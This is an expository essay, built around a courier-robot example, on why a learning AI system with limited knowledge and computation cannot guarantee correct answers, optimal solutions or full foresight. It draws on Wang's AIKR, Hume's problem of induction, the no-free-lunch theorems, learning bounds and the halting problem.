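# Why an AI system with limited knowledge and computation cannot guarantee correct answers, best solutions or full foresight

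## What the argument claims and what it assumes

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has limited information, memory and speed. Often its information is not enough to settle a question, or the calculation that would settle it takes too long. One argument in the theory of AI concludes from these limits that a system that learns as it goes cannot guarantee that its answers are correct, that its solutions are the best available, or that it has foreseen everything its actions will cause. The computer scientist Pei Wang gives an explicit version of this argument in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

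Suppose an office building uses a courier robot. The robot starts without a map, learns the rooms and lifts by driving around, accepts parcels whenever people bring them to the front desk, and has to finish its deliveries within an eight-hour day. One morning a visitor asks it where the accounts department is. The robot answers "fourth floor" because it delivered there yesterday, but the department moved overnight, so the answer is false. Its round before lunch takes fifty minutes. The same stops in another order would have taken forty-four, but the robot had no time to compare all the orders. In the afternoon it leaves a box beside a glass door, as it has done many times, and a cleaner steering a trolley around the box cracks the glass. The robot did not foresee the accident because nothing it had learned connected boxes with trolleys.

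An answer is correct if it is true, and a program or plan is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it has to do. A solution is optimal if no available alternative is better by a stated measure, here minutes of driving. Full foresight means having anticipated every effect of an action, including kinds the system has never encountered.

### Guarantee and reliability

A guarantee is an assurance that holds in every case within a stated range, whereas reliability is a high rate of success. "The robot takes every parcel to the right room" is a guarantee, so a single misdelivered parcel refutes it. "The robot takes at least 99 parcels in 100 to the right room" is a claim about reliability, and it can still be true after several misdeliveries.

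Let R be the range of problems, and let C(x) mean that the system's response to problem x is correct. A guarantee of correctness means that C(x) holds for every x in R. A claim of reliability means that C(x) holds for a large share of R, with each problem weighted by how often it occurs. The guarantee therefore depends on the hardest problem in R, however rare, while a rare problem has little effect on this weighted share.

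A promise about a rate can also be a guarantee. "At least 99 parcels in 100, on every working day" is a guarantee because a single working day below that rate would refute it.

The argument claims that nobody can guarantee the system's success, which is a weaker claim than that the system will fail. A delivery robot might work for ten years without a misdelivery, even though nobody could have promised this on its first morning. The argument also does not imply that the robot's answers are usually wrong. Wang explicitly denies that the lack of guaranteed solutions makes all strategies equally good, because a system can use its past experience to predict what comes next, which helps whenever the future resembles the past in the relevant respects.

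### From bounded rationality to insufficient resources

The ideal of a perfectly rational agent is older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, such an agent in economic theory has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which option is best. Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations when making complex choices, and that the scheme left no room for "unanticipated consequences". He wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity real organisms have, and in 1957 he named it bounded rationality.

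Simon proposed an alternative to optimising, later called satisficing, which means accepting a solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable, and who must take or refuse each offer before the next arrives, can simply take the first offer of at least that amount. Satisficing can also shorten a search enormously. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in a chess middle game (eight by each side) allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but a search for clearly won positions cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. Satisficing can even guarantee a satisfactory outcome if the search finds an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. But such an option may not exist, and the guarantee depends on the list of possible outcomes being complete. A robot that accepts a plan to deliver all parcels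 by five o'clock can still be delayed by a flooded corridor that was not on its list.

Building on Simon, Wang proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This adds a harder condition, the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), under which a system is finite, works in real time, and is open.

A system is finite in this sense if its storage capacity and processing speed stay roughly constant over any given period. This is true of every machine, but Wang also requires the system to manage the shortage itself. The section *Intelligence under restriction* in Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, gives the example of a file that will not fit on a full disk, where the user rather than the computer usually decides what to delete.

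Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy, and that each has a time limit for a response. The limit may be a deadline or only "as soon as possible". In both cases a solution loses value as time passes, and a correct one may be worthless if it is late. An algorithm that needs three seconds to finish usually has no result to give after two.

An open system can receive information and tasks with any content, as long as they come in a form it can take in. The courier may accept only typed requests, but a request can still name a room the courier has never seen or contradict what it learned last week.

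Knowledge and resources are insufficient relative to the problems a system faces. In Wang's usage, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure with the resources it has. AIKR describes the system's overall situation rather than every task, so some tasks can still be easy, such as returning to a charging dock. Wang locates the insufficiency at the start of a task, when the system has no ready procedure to rely on and no time to consider every possibility. This is Wang's reply to the objection that any task the system completes to its satisfaction must have been within its knowledge and resources.

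Wang infers from AIKR that "there cannot be absolutely correct or optimal solutions". An open system can always encounter an observation that contradicts a well-supported prediction, and a system under time pressure has to ignore possibilities it has identified as relevant, one of which might have led to a better solution. Taken literally, the conclusion is stronger than these reasons support. They show only that no solution is guaranteed to be correct or optimal. A solution can still be correct, as when the robot answers "fourth floor" and the department has not moved.

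Ordinary computing can offer guarantees when the range of valid inputs is stated, a proof covers all of them, and the time and memory needed are known. Wang's *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* describes how programmers meet these conditions. They first specify which inputs are valid and what output each requires. They then design an algorithm that produces the right output for every valid input, analyse how its use of time and memory grows with the size of the problem, and only then write the code. A sorting program built this way responds to a list according to only the algorithm and the list, regardless of what the program did before.

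The method fails if nobody can specify the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, if nobody has an algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more resources than the system has. Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for such conditions. NARS attaches a measure of evidence to each belief and divides its processing time among many tasks. It may answer a question, replace the answer with a better one later, or drop the question unanswered, and it may handle the same question differently the next time. Each step of inference is still an ordinary computation, but there is no fixed mapping from a question to its answer, so a proof of correctness has nothing to apply to. Wang offers only the modest assurance that a hard problem will not paralyse NARS. Where knowledge and resources are sufficient, Wang recommends ordinary computation for its correctness, efficiency and stability.

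Engineers have adopted the same premises. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, took AIKR as a foundation for systems meant to control robots, cars and power grids. They concluded that one can expect a best effort from such systems but not optimal behaviour, and they restricted their design to missions that do not require strict determinism. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's ideas to today's AI agents, which are given a goal and work out a course of action while they run, using whatever tools they find.

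Foster also suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. By that standard, the courier behaved correctly when it sent the visitor to the fourth floor. The standard is useful for judging conduct, but the guarantee in dispute is about whether the answer is true, so "correct" still means "true" below.

### Finite systems that carry guarantees

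It is tempting to shorten the argument to "every real machine is finite, so no real machine can guarantee anything". That version is false.

A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers is as finite as a device can be. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and an engineer can check the design against every one of them. The result is a guarantee of correctness over the whole stated range. (The guarantee covers the design. A transistor that burns out is outside it.)

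In noughts and crosses, a small program can guarantee the other two things, optimality and foresight. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in the game, so the program can work backwards from the finished boards and store the best move for each position. Its play is then optimal as measured by the result of the game, because it gets the best result it can force from any position and never loses from the empty board. It also has foresight within the game, because it has already accounted for every reply the rules allow, although it cannot tell which one its opponent will choose.

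Both systems are resource-bounded, meaning that they have finite memory, speed and time to respond. They have guarantees because their problems are small enough and fixed in advance. If the noughts-and-crosses program had to play chess on the same machine, its guarantee would no longer hold. Conversely, the courier robot could have all three kinds of guarantee if it worked in a sealed building with four rooms, one fixed daily list of parcels and nobody else about.

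So the argument needs a premise about whether the system's knowledge and resources are sufficient for its problems. *Intelligence under restriction* says that most existing AI systems have limited knowledge and resources, but enough for the goals they attempt, and that they attempt no others. Wang regards "insufficient" as a stricter word than "bounded" because a system that is merely bounded can restrict itself to tasks it can handle, which an open system cannot do.

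### The argument in full

With the missing premise in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system is finite: its memory and processing speed are limited.
2. It works in real time: problems can arrive at any moment, and each leaves only a limited time to respond.
3. It is open: the problems and observations it may meet are not confined to those its knowledge covers.
4. Its knowledge falls short: for some problems it may meet, what it knows fits more than one answer, or more than one outcome of an action.
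5. Its resources fall short: for some problems it may meet, every method that would settle the matter takes more time or memory than it has.
6. It responds to such problems with definite answers and actions.
7. It is adaptive: its behaviour changes with its experience.

The conclusion is that there is no guarantee, across all the problems the system may meet, that its answers are correct, that its solutions are optimal, or that it has foreseen every effect of its actions.

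Premises 1 to 3 are the three parts of AIKR, and premises 4 and 5 explain what "insufficient" means. The claim that the system cannot guarantee correct answers rests mainly on premise 4. When the system's knowledge fits two answers to a problem, it gives one of them (premise 6). That answer could be false even if everything the system knows is true, so its knowledge cannot guarantee that the answer is correct. Premise 5 adds a different case, in which the facts settle the answer but the system cannot work it out in time.

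Premise 6 is easy to overlook, and Wang does not list it as a separate assumption. A system that says "I don't know" says nothing false, so abstaining might preserve a guarantee of correctness, but it would reduce coverage, the share of questions that get a definite answer. Abstaining helps less with guarantees of best solutions and full foresight, because a courier that stands still has not found the best route, and a robot parked in a corridor still has effects it may not foresee.

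The claim about optimality depends mainly on premise 5. When time runs out, some orders of the stops remain that the robot has neither tried nor excluded by reasoning, and any of them might be quicker. The second condition is needed because leaving possibilities untried is harmless if a theorem rules them out. For example, a list of twenty names has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, but a good sorting algorithm finds the right one with fewer than a hundred comparisons. Wang's remark that a system under time pressure must omit possibilities therefore does not prove the claim. One also has to show that no shortcut can solve the problem at hand in the time available. The claim depends partly on premise 4 as well, since a robot that does not know of the goods lift cannot include it in any comparison.

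The claim that an AI system cannot have full foresight rests on premises 3 and 4 together. If a system knows the possible outcomes but not which one will follow, it can prepare for each, as the noughts-and-crosses program does. The problem is harder in an open world, where the list of outcomes may be incomplete, as the robot's was when it left out the cracked door. Premise 5 adds a further difficulty, because even known causes combine into more chains of events than a finite machine can follow.

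Unlimited computation would remove premise 5 but not premise 4. No amount of calculation would have told the courier that the accounts department had moved overnight. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has unlimited computation, but as Wang describes it, AIXI does not know which environment it is in and has to judge from its observations so far, preferring the simplest prediction that fits them. Hutter and Shane Legg, whom *Intelligence under restriction* quotes, hold that limits on resources do not belong in a definition of intelligence, because if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang answers that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. Their dispute is over what counts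 as intelligence, so the argument about guarantees does not depend on who is right.

Premise 7 matters for assurances given in advance. *Intelligence defined*, another section of Wang's online book, calls a fixed system "instinctive". Such a system always gives the same solution to the same problem, so a laboratory test shows how it will handle that problem later. An adaptive system's solutions change as it gains experience. An engineer who knows more than the robot, and has the floor plan and staff list, may be able to vouch for its answers on the first day. By the thirtieth day, those answers also depend on the corridors, parcels and instructions the robot has encountered since, which the engineer has not seen.

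## What finite evidence can and cannot establish

Suppose the courier robot has taken nine parcels to the accounts department, each time on the fourth floor, and a tenth arrives. The nine deliveries are good evidence about where to take it. But the robot's record would be the same if the department had moved this morning, so the record alone does not settle the answer. More deliveries would not solve this problem, because the record never includes the next delivery. The robot has to add an assumption, such as that the department has not moved, and any assurance about its conclusion is only as good as that assumption.

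### Hume's problem of induction

Philosophers call a step from observed cases to an unobserved one an inductive inference. The best-known argument that nothing justifies such a step is in the philosopher David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). His main example was bread, which has nourished us so far and which we expect to nourish us again. Applied to the courier, his argument runs as follows.

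1. The robot's record concerns past parcels, and its conclusion concerns the next one. To connect them it needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this premise the Uniformity Principle.
2. An argument for the principle must rest either on reasoning alone or on experience.
3. Reasoning alone can prove only what nobody can deny without contradiction, as in arithmetic. There is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes, or that the accounts department has moved. So reasoning alone cannot prove the principle.
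4. Every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. "The principle has worked so far, so it will go on working" is an argument of this kind. It is circular, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".
5. So no argument supports the principle, and the inference from past parcels to the next one has no basis in reasoning.

Hume thought that habit produces our expectations, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

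The third step, that a change would involve no contradiction, is enough to show that there is no guarantee. The charge of circularity supports a more radical claim, that we don't even have a good reason to think the fourth floor is likely. Someone can reject that claim and still accept that there is no guarantee.

Some philosophers accept that induction supports itself and deny that this circularity is a fault, since even the rules of deduction have no deeper support. But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. For example, the rule "expect the opposite of what has mostly happened" has mostly failed, so by its own standard we should expect it to succeed.

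The philosopher Elliott Sober identified a different mistake in Hume's argument. Hume moved from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inductive inference needs". When the courier predicts where the accounts department will be, it assumes that departments seldom move, but it relies on a different assumption when it predicts how long the lift will take. Each assumption can have its own evidence, so the reasoning need not be circular. But that evidence depends on further assumptions, which leads to a regress.

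Probability theory supports a more modest conclusion. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, replacing each one, and the first 100 are all white. If every proportion of white balls was equally likely at the start, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that the next ball is white. This calculation is correct if the draws are independent and the urn's contents stay the same. An office building may not meet those conditions, and even with the urn, the next ball may be black.

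### The no-free-lunch theorem

Machine learning has a mathematical counterpart to Hume's point. In supervised learning, a system receives example inputs with their correct labels, then has to label inputs it has not seen. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved results about this task that are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the basic version. If the labels are yes or no, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside its training examples, averaged uniformly over every possible labelling of the inputs, which is the same as random guessing.

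Suppose each of four offices, A, B, C and D, either has someone in at noon to sign for a parcel or does not. The courier robot has visited A and B and found someone in both times. All four possibilities for C and D still fit what it has seen. The table shows how many predictions would be correct, out of two, for each pair of predictions the robot could make about C and D.

| Prediction for C and D | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
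|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row contains one 2, two 1s and one 0, so every prediction averages one right out of two, however the robot arrived at it. "Both were in, so the others will be too" does no better than "both were in, so the others will be out".

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general formula. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. At any unseen input, each label occurs in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them, or 1/k of the total. In the office example, four labellings fit the data, and two of them have "yes" at office C.

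The share does not depend on m. If the robot had visited all but two of a million offices, four labellings would still fit and the average would still be one right out of two. The theorem stops applying only when every input has been checked, as with the 8-bit multiplier.

A learner that improves as it goes faces the same limit. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, a person predicts each morning, from the previous days, whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history.

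A learning method's good track record does not establish that it will work on the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with the same count, which puts Hume's circle in mathematical form. They treat each past learning problem as a single example, and what the next problem will be like as the thing to learn. The past problems then leave every possible next problem open, in equal numbers.

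In a toy model of evolution, each creature in an infinite population carries a fixed rule for responding to inputs and dies if its rule gives a wrong response. After three days and three inputs, every survivor has responded correctly each time. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, the survival rate on a new input is no better than chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if the original population was skewed so that rules that were right on earlier inputs tended to be right on new ones too.

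### Does equal weighting matter?

The theorem's obvious weak point is that its average gives every labelling the same weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which learning is impossible. In such a universe, every unseen label is a fair coin toss, so all methods do equally badly.

Wolpert's claim was about what one can prove without assumptions about the labels, not that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. He also defended equal weighting by arguing that for every uneven weighting that favours algorithm A over algorithm B, another favours B over A, so the uniform case is the average one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument assumes equal weighting again, this time over the weightings themselves. They conclude that Wolpert must justify the uniform assumption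 and has not done so. Critics of the assumption do not have to prove that the world follows some other distribution.

The objection succeeds against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it does not affect whether a guarantee is possible. A guarantee has to hold in every case within its range, so the weights are irrelevant. If the robot predicts that both C and D have someone in, both predictions are wrong in one of the four possibilities. A guarantee has to rule out that possibility, however unlikely it is, and the two visits do not rule it out.

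Sterkenburg and Grünwald retain a weaker theorem that does not require weighting the possible situations. Under this theorem, any algorithm that works from data alone performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well, so it can fail even where success is possible.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves results of this kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many. Once a method has stopped making mistakes, its own predictions fix the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning leads to at most one success. The finite beginnings can be numbered, so the successes can be too, but the set of all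 infinite sequences is uncountable. No method is best, because reversing all of a method's predictions gives a rival that succeeds only where the original fails.

Transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, work well on text, images, sound and physical measurements. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) attributes their success to built-in tendencies that match the structure of the problems people care about. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that does not come from the data. A bias can be broadly useful without contradicting the theorem, because the problems people care about are a tiny and highly structured selection from all possible labellings.

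### Favouring simple hypotheses

The most ambitious reply is to look for one bias that suits every problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems absurd when applied to the real world. If every raven so far has been black, they do not think the next is as likely to be white as black. They propose favouring simple explanations, using a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

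Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could be generating the observations. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. As observations come in, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to those that predicted them badly. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation, predicts this way.

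The method has a real mathematical guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out for weighted averages in general. Let w be the starting weight of some predictor in the pool. For any sequence of observations x, let μ(x) be the probability which that predictor gives to x, and let ξ(x) be the probability which the weighted average gives to it. The average includes w·μ(x) as one of its terms, and no term is negative, so

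ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), and therefore −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) − log w.

The total loss of the average, −log ξ(x), is a penalty that grows as the average gives less probability to what actually happens. This loss exceeds that of the chosen predictor by at most −log w, however long the sequence. For a 500-bit program with weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the excess is at most 500 bits in total, or 0.0005 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

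This guarantee covers total loss compared with a rival, and it allows errors at any particular moment. Suppose the courier robot is considering two programs on day 29. One keeps accounts on the fourth floor permanently, and the other moves it from the fourth floor to the second on day 30. Both fit every delivery so far. The second program gets less weight because it is longer, as it must contain a date and another floor. If it is the true one, the robot goes to the wrong floor on day 30. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that induction deals with an uncertain environment "for which no hard guarantees can be made".

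The preference for simplicity also needs a defence. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. An unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. The function x gives 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well and gives 9. Most people prefer the first because it is simpler. But the length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and in some possible languages the second function has the shorter description. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias.

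Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and favouring hypotheses that are easy to reach from the information and tools a learner already has. A rival can then do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This explains why we can reasonably not worry about a rival with next year's sports results written into it, but it does not ensure that the true hypothesis is easy to reach.

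Finally, no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, which Sterkenburg restates, shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never settles on the right forecasts for this sequence. Yet a program generates the sequence, so a different predictor could get every bit right. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, and a real machine has to use an approximation that will fail to learn some computable patterns.

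### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a less ambitious reply that is more useful to an engineer. The no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as something that turns data into predictions. Many standard methods also take a model, a set of hypotheses that the user chooses for the problem at hand. The model carries the bias, and one can determine mathematically whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

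Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis in the set with the fewest errors on the training examples. Wolpert interprets his theorems as showing that this method is no better than its opposite, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors. Relative to a model, however, the two methods perform very differently. Given enough independent examples from a fixed source, the first picks a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the set, while the second picks one nearly as bad as the worst.

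A standard result of learning theory shows how many examples are enough when the set is finite and contains the truth. The learner may choose any hypothesis that fits all its examples. The result is a "probably approximately correct" bound, and it requires

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

- n is the number of training examples.
- H is the set of hypotheses, |H| is how many it contains, and ln is the natural logarithm.
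- ε (epsilon) is the error rate the user will tolerate on new cases.
- δ (delta) is the probability the user will tolerate of ending up with a worse error rate than ε.

To prove the bound, call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. A random example agrees with a given bad hypothesis with probability less than 1 − ε, so n independent examples all agree with it with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the bound.

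Finite evidence can establish a good deal when the set of possibilities is small enough. Suppose that twenty yes/no settings define a rule for predicting whether someone will be in to sign for a parcel, which makes 2²⁰ possible rules, a little over a million. For an error rate of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) and a 5% risk of missing that target (δ = 0.05), the bound gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,690 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 more.

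But the result does not guarantee correct answers. The chosen rule may still be wrong in 1% of cases, and those may all be of one kind, such as the rooms the robot seldom visits. There is also a 5% chance that the examples were unrepresentative and the rule's error rate is above 1%. The learner cannot tell whether this has happened from the rule's perfect fit to the examples. More examples can reduce both numbers, with about 16,900 needed for an error rate of 0.1%, but reducing either number to zero would take infinitely many.

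The bound also assumes that the true rule is in the set. Without that assumption, Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a weaker bound of √(ln|H|/(2n)) on the expected gap between the chosen rule and the best one in the set. For the same million rules, reducing this gap to one percentage point takes about 69,000 examples, and even the best rule in the set may be poor.

Neither formula helps with choosing the set, since both depend only on its size. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, Ebtekar and colleagues compare two sets of 361 functions each. One contains the straight lines, including the function x, and the other contains the cubic functions that share their two leading terms with the more complicated rival. Each set does badly on most samples generated by the other's function, so someone has to choose between them on grounds other than size. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say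 that justifying the model leads back to Hume's original problem.

### Distribution shift

Both bounds assume that training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same source, and the error rate ε is an average over that source. If the situations a system now meets differ from those it learned from, which is called a distribution shift, the bounds no longer apply.

A rule's error rate can rise when its inputs change, even if every fact stays the same. Suppose the courier's rule is wrong only about deliveries after six in the evening, which made up 1% of its training examples. Its error rate is 1%, as expected, until the building moves all deliveries to after six. The rule is then wrong every time.

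If the mix of cases shifts after training but no kind of case becomes more than c times as common as it was, the error rate can rise to at most c times its old value, because each kind of error also becomes at most c times as common. With an old rate of 1% and c = 5, the new rate is at most 5%. Using this guarantee requires knowing c, and no finite c exists if the new mix includes a kind of case that never occurred in training.

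The correct answers can change as well. When the accounts department moves, the inputs look the same, but a rule that was right about them is now wrong. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the assumption that examples come independently from one source can be relaxed to allow a source whose statistics stay constant over time, but not much further. Even this weaker assumption is not guaranteed to hold for an open system.

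### How Wang's logic records the limit

Wang built these limits into the way NARS, his reasoning system, represents beliefs. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses two numbers for each belief instead of a single probability. Let w⁺ be the amount of evidence in favour of a statement and w the total amount of evidence for and against it. Then

frequency = w⁺/w and confidence = w/(w + k),

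where k is a positive constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is, whichever way it points. Someone who has seen one crow, a black one, and someone who has seen 10,000 crows, all black, have the same frequency of 1 for "crows are black", but the first has a confidence of 0.5 and the second of 0.9999.

After nine deliveries to the fourth floor, the courier's belief about the accounts department has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. After 999 deliveries, the confidence would be 0.999. No finite amount of evidence brings it to 1, because w + k is always larger than w. Wang reserves a confidence of 1 for matters of definition, such as mathematics, which observations cannot revise. Because Wang chose the formula to keep beliefs about the world always open to revision, this result does not independently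 prove Hume's point.

A confidence of 0.9 means that the existing evidence would still make up 90% of the total after one more unit arrived. It measures stability, and is easily misread as a 90% chance of being right. For a forecast, Wang combines the two numbers into an expectation, (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), which is 0.95 for the nine deliveries. If k is 2, this is the same as Laplace's rule for the urn. A larger k makes the system more cautious, and Wang calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value. The choice of k is a small inductive bias that the evidence does not determine.

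Now suppose the department moves to the second floor, and the robot always tries the floor with the higher expectation, counts all deliveries equally, and finds the right floor after each mistake.

| | Expectation for fourth floor | Expectation for second floor | Robot's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After no mistakes | 0.95 | no evidence yet | fourth |
| After one mistake | 0.86 | 0.75 | fourth |
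| After two mistakes | 0.79 | 0.83 | second |

After the first mistake, the confidence of the belief about the fourth floor rises from 0.90 to 0.91, because the failure is also evidence. The robot goes to the wrong floor twice before it chooses a different one. With 999 earlier deliveries instead of nine, it would go to the wrong floor 22 times. A longer record makes the robot less likely to be misled by a chance event, but slower to respond to a lasting change.

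One remedy is to let evidence expire. According to *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026), the current version of the logic counts evidence for a statement about an event only within a certain period. A short period would bring the courier to the second floor sooner, but it would also discard evidence from old deliveries that was still useful for finding departments that had not moved.

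## Why some questions defeat any fixed procedure, even with all the facts

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a choice between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and holds $200 otherwise. Anyone who can read the blackboard has all the facts, because the definition of a square root fixes the digit. But very few people could say straight away whether to take the box.

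When the accounts department moved overnight, the courier robot's evidence fitted two answers, and it needed a new fact to choose between them. The facts about the box, by contrast, fit only one answer, and the difficulty is working it out. A computer can find the 10,000th digit in well under a second. But for some families of questions, no procedure can work out the right answer every time, even with unlimited time and memory.

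### The halting problem

Suppose people can send the courier robot small programs, such as "visit every room on this list, then stop". A program that never stops would occupy the robot forever, so the robot needs to identify such programs before it accepts them. It has the full text of each program, and if a program takes no further input, that text determines whether it will stop.

The robot can simulate the program and wait, but this gives an answer only if the program stops. A program that is still running after an hour may stop in the next minute or never. Reading its code may not help either. For example, a short program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b and c and whole-number powers n greater than 2, one at a time, and stop if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program runs forever, but showing that required a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians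 more than 350 years.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Strachey (1965) recalled in a letter to *The Computer Journal* that Turing had told him a proof in 1953, which takes only a few lines.

1. Suppose someone has written a checker, T. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly answers either "halts" or "runs forever".
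2. Write a new program, P, that contains a copy of T and applies it to P's own text. (Programs can do this. P might simply read the file that stores it.)
3. If T answers "halts", P goes into an endless loop. If T answers "runs forever", P stops.
4. So if T answers "halts", P runs forever, and if T answers "runs forever", P halts. Either way, T is wrong about P.
5. This contradicts the supposition that T is right about every program. No such checker can exist.

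The proof makes no assumption about how T works, so it also applies to a faster or cleverer checker. That checker will be wrong about a different program, one that contains the new checker. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses the same method, constructing a sequence that always differs from the forecast.

Strachey concluded that the function T "cannot exist", which is slightly too strong. Every program either halts or does not, so there is a correct answer for each, but no program can give the correct answer for all of them.

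### Systems that must always answer

The same proof limits any question-answering system that must answer yes or no. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, states this limit for a system F that a computer can run and that answers every question of the form "Is x in the set A?". If no algorithm can decide membership of A, F must answer at least one of these questions wrongly, because otherwise F would be such an algorithm. When A is the set of programs that halt, an F that was always right would be the impossible checker T.

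The result depends only on F's inputs and outputs, so it holds whether F is a neural network, a set of logical rules or a mixture of the two. Imamura applies it to language models by defining a hallucination narrowly, as an incorrect definite answer to a yes-or-no question.

F must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a thousand, adding a table of the right answers for those thousand would produce a program that solves the halting problem. The proof shows that no such program can exist, whether or not anyone knows how to compile the table.

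Random guessing does not help either. Suppose a system tosses coins and, for each program, has a better than even chance of answering correctly. An ordinary computer could then work through the possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, until sequences with a combined probability above one half had all led to the same answer. That answer would have to be right, so the computer would have solved the halting problem. Since no computer can do that, any coin-tossing system is right at most half the time on some programs.

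Learning changes which questions a system gets wrong. A courier that learns may answer the same question differently next week, but at any moment its program and memory determine how it would answer the next question. If it has to answer yes or no, there is some question it would get wrong at that moment.

Missing knowledge is one reason a system cannot guarantee correct answers. The forced-answer result gives a second reason, which applies even when the system has all the facts, provided that it accepts questions about arbitrary programs and always gives a definite answer. A system can avoid the result by restricting the questions it accepts or by sometimes saying "I don't know", but it then answers fewer questions.

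This is also a worst-case result and, as Imamura points out, does not estimate how often deployed systems hallucinate. Infinitely many wrong answers can still be a tiny share of all answers, and they may all concern programs that nobody will ever write. Undecidability does not explain why a language model gives the wrong date for a battle.

### Rice's theorem

A user might want to know more about a program than whether it halts. For example, the person in charge of the courier might ask whether a program will ever make the robot unlock the server room. No procedure can answer this question for every program, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem.

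To see why, take any program R and write a new program for the robot that first runs R with the robot's motors and lock controls disconnected. If R halts, the new program reconnects the controls and unlocks the server room. If R runs forever, the robot never unlocks the room. Anyone who could tell whether the new program unlocks the room could therefore tell whether R halts.

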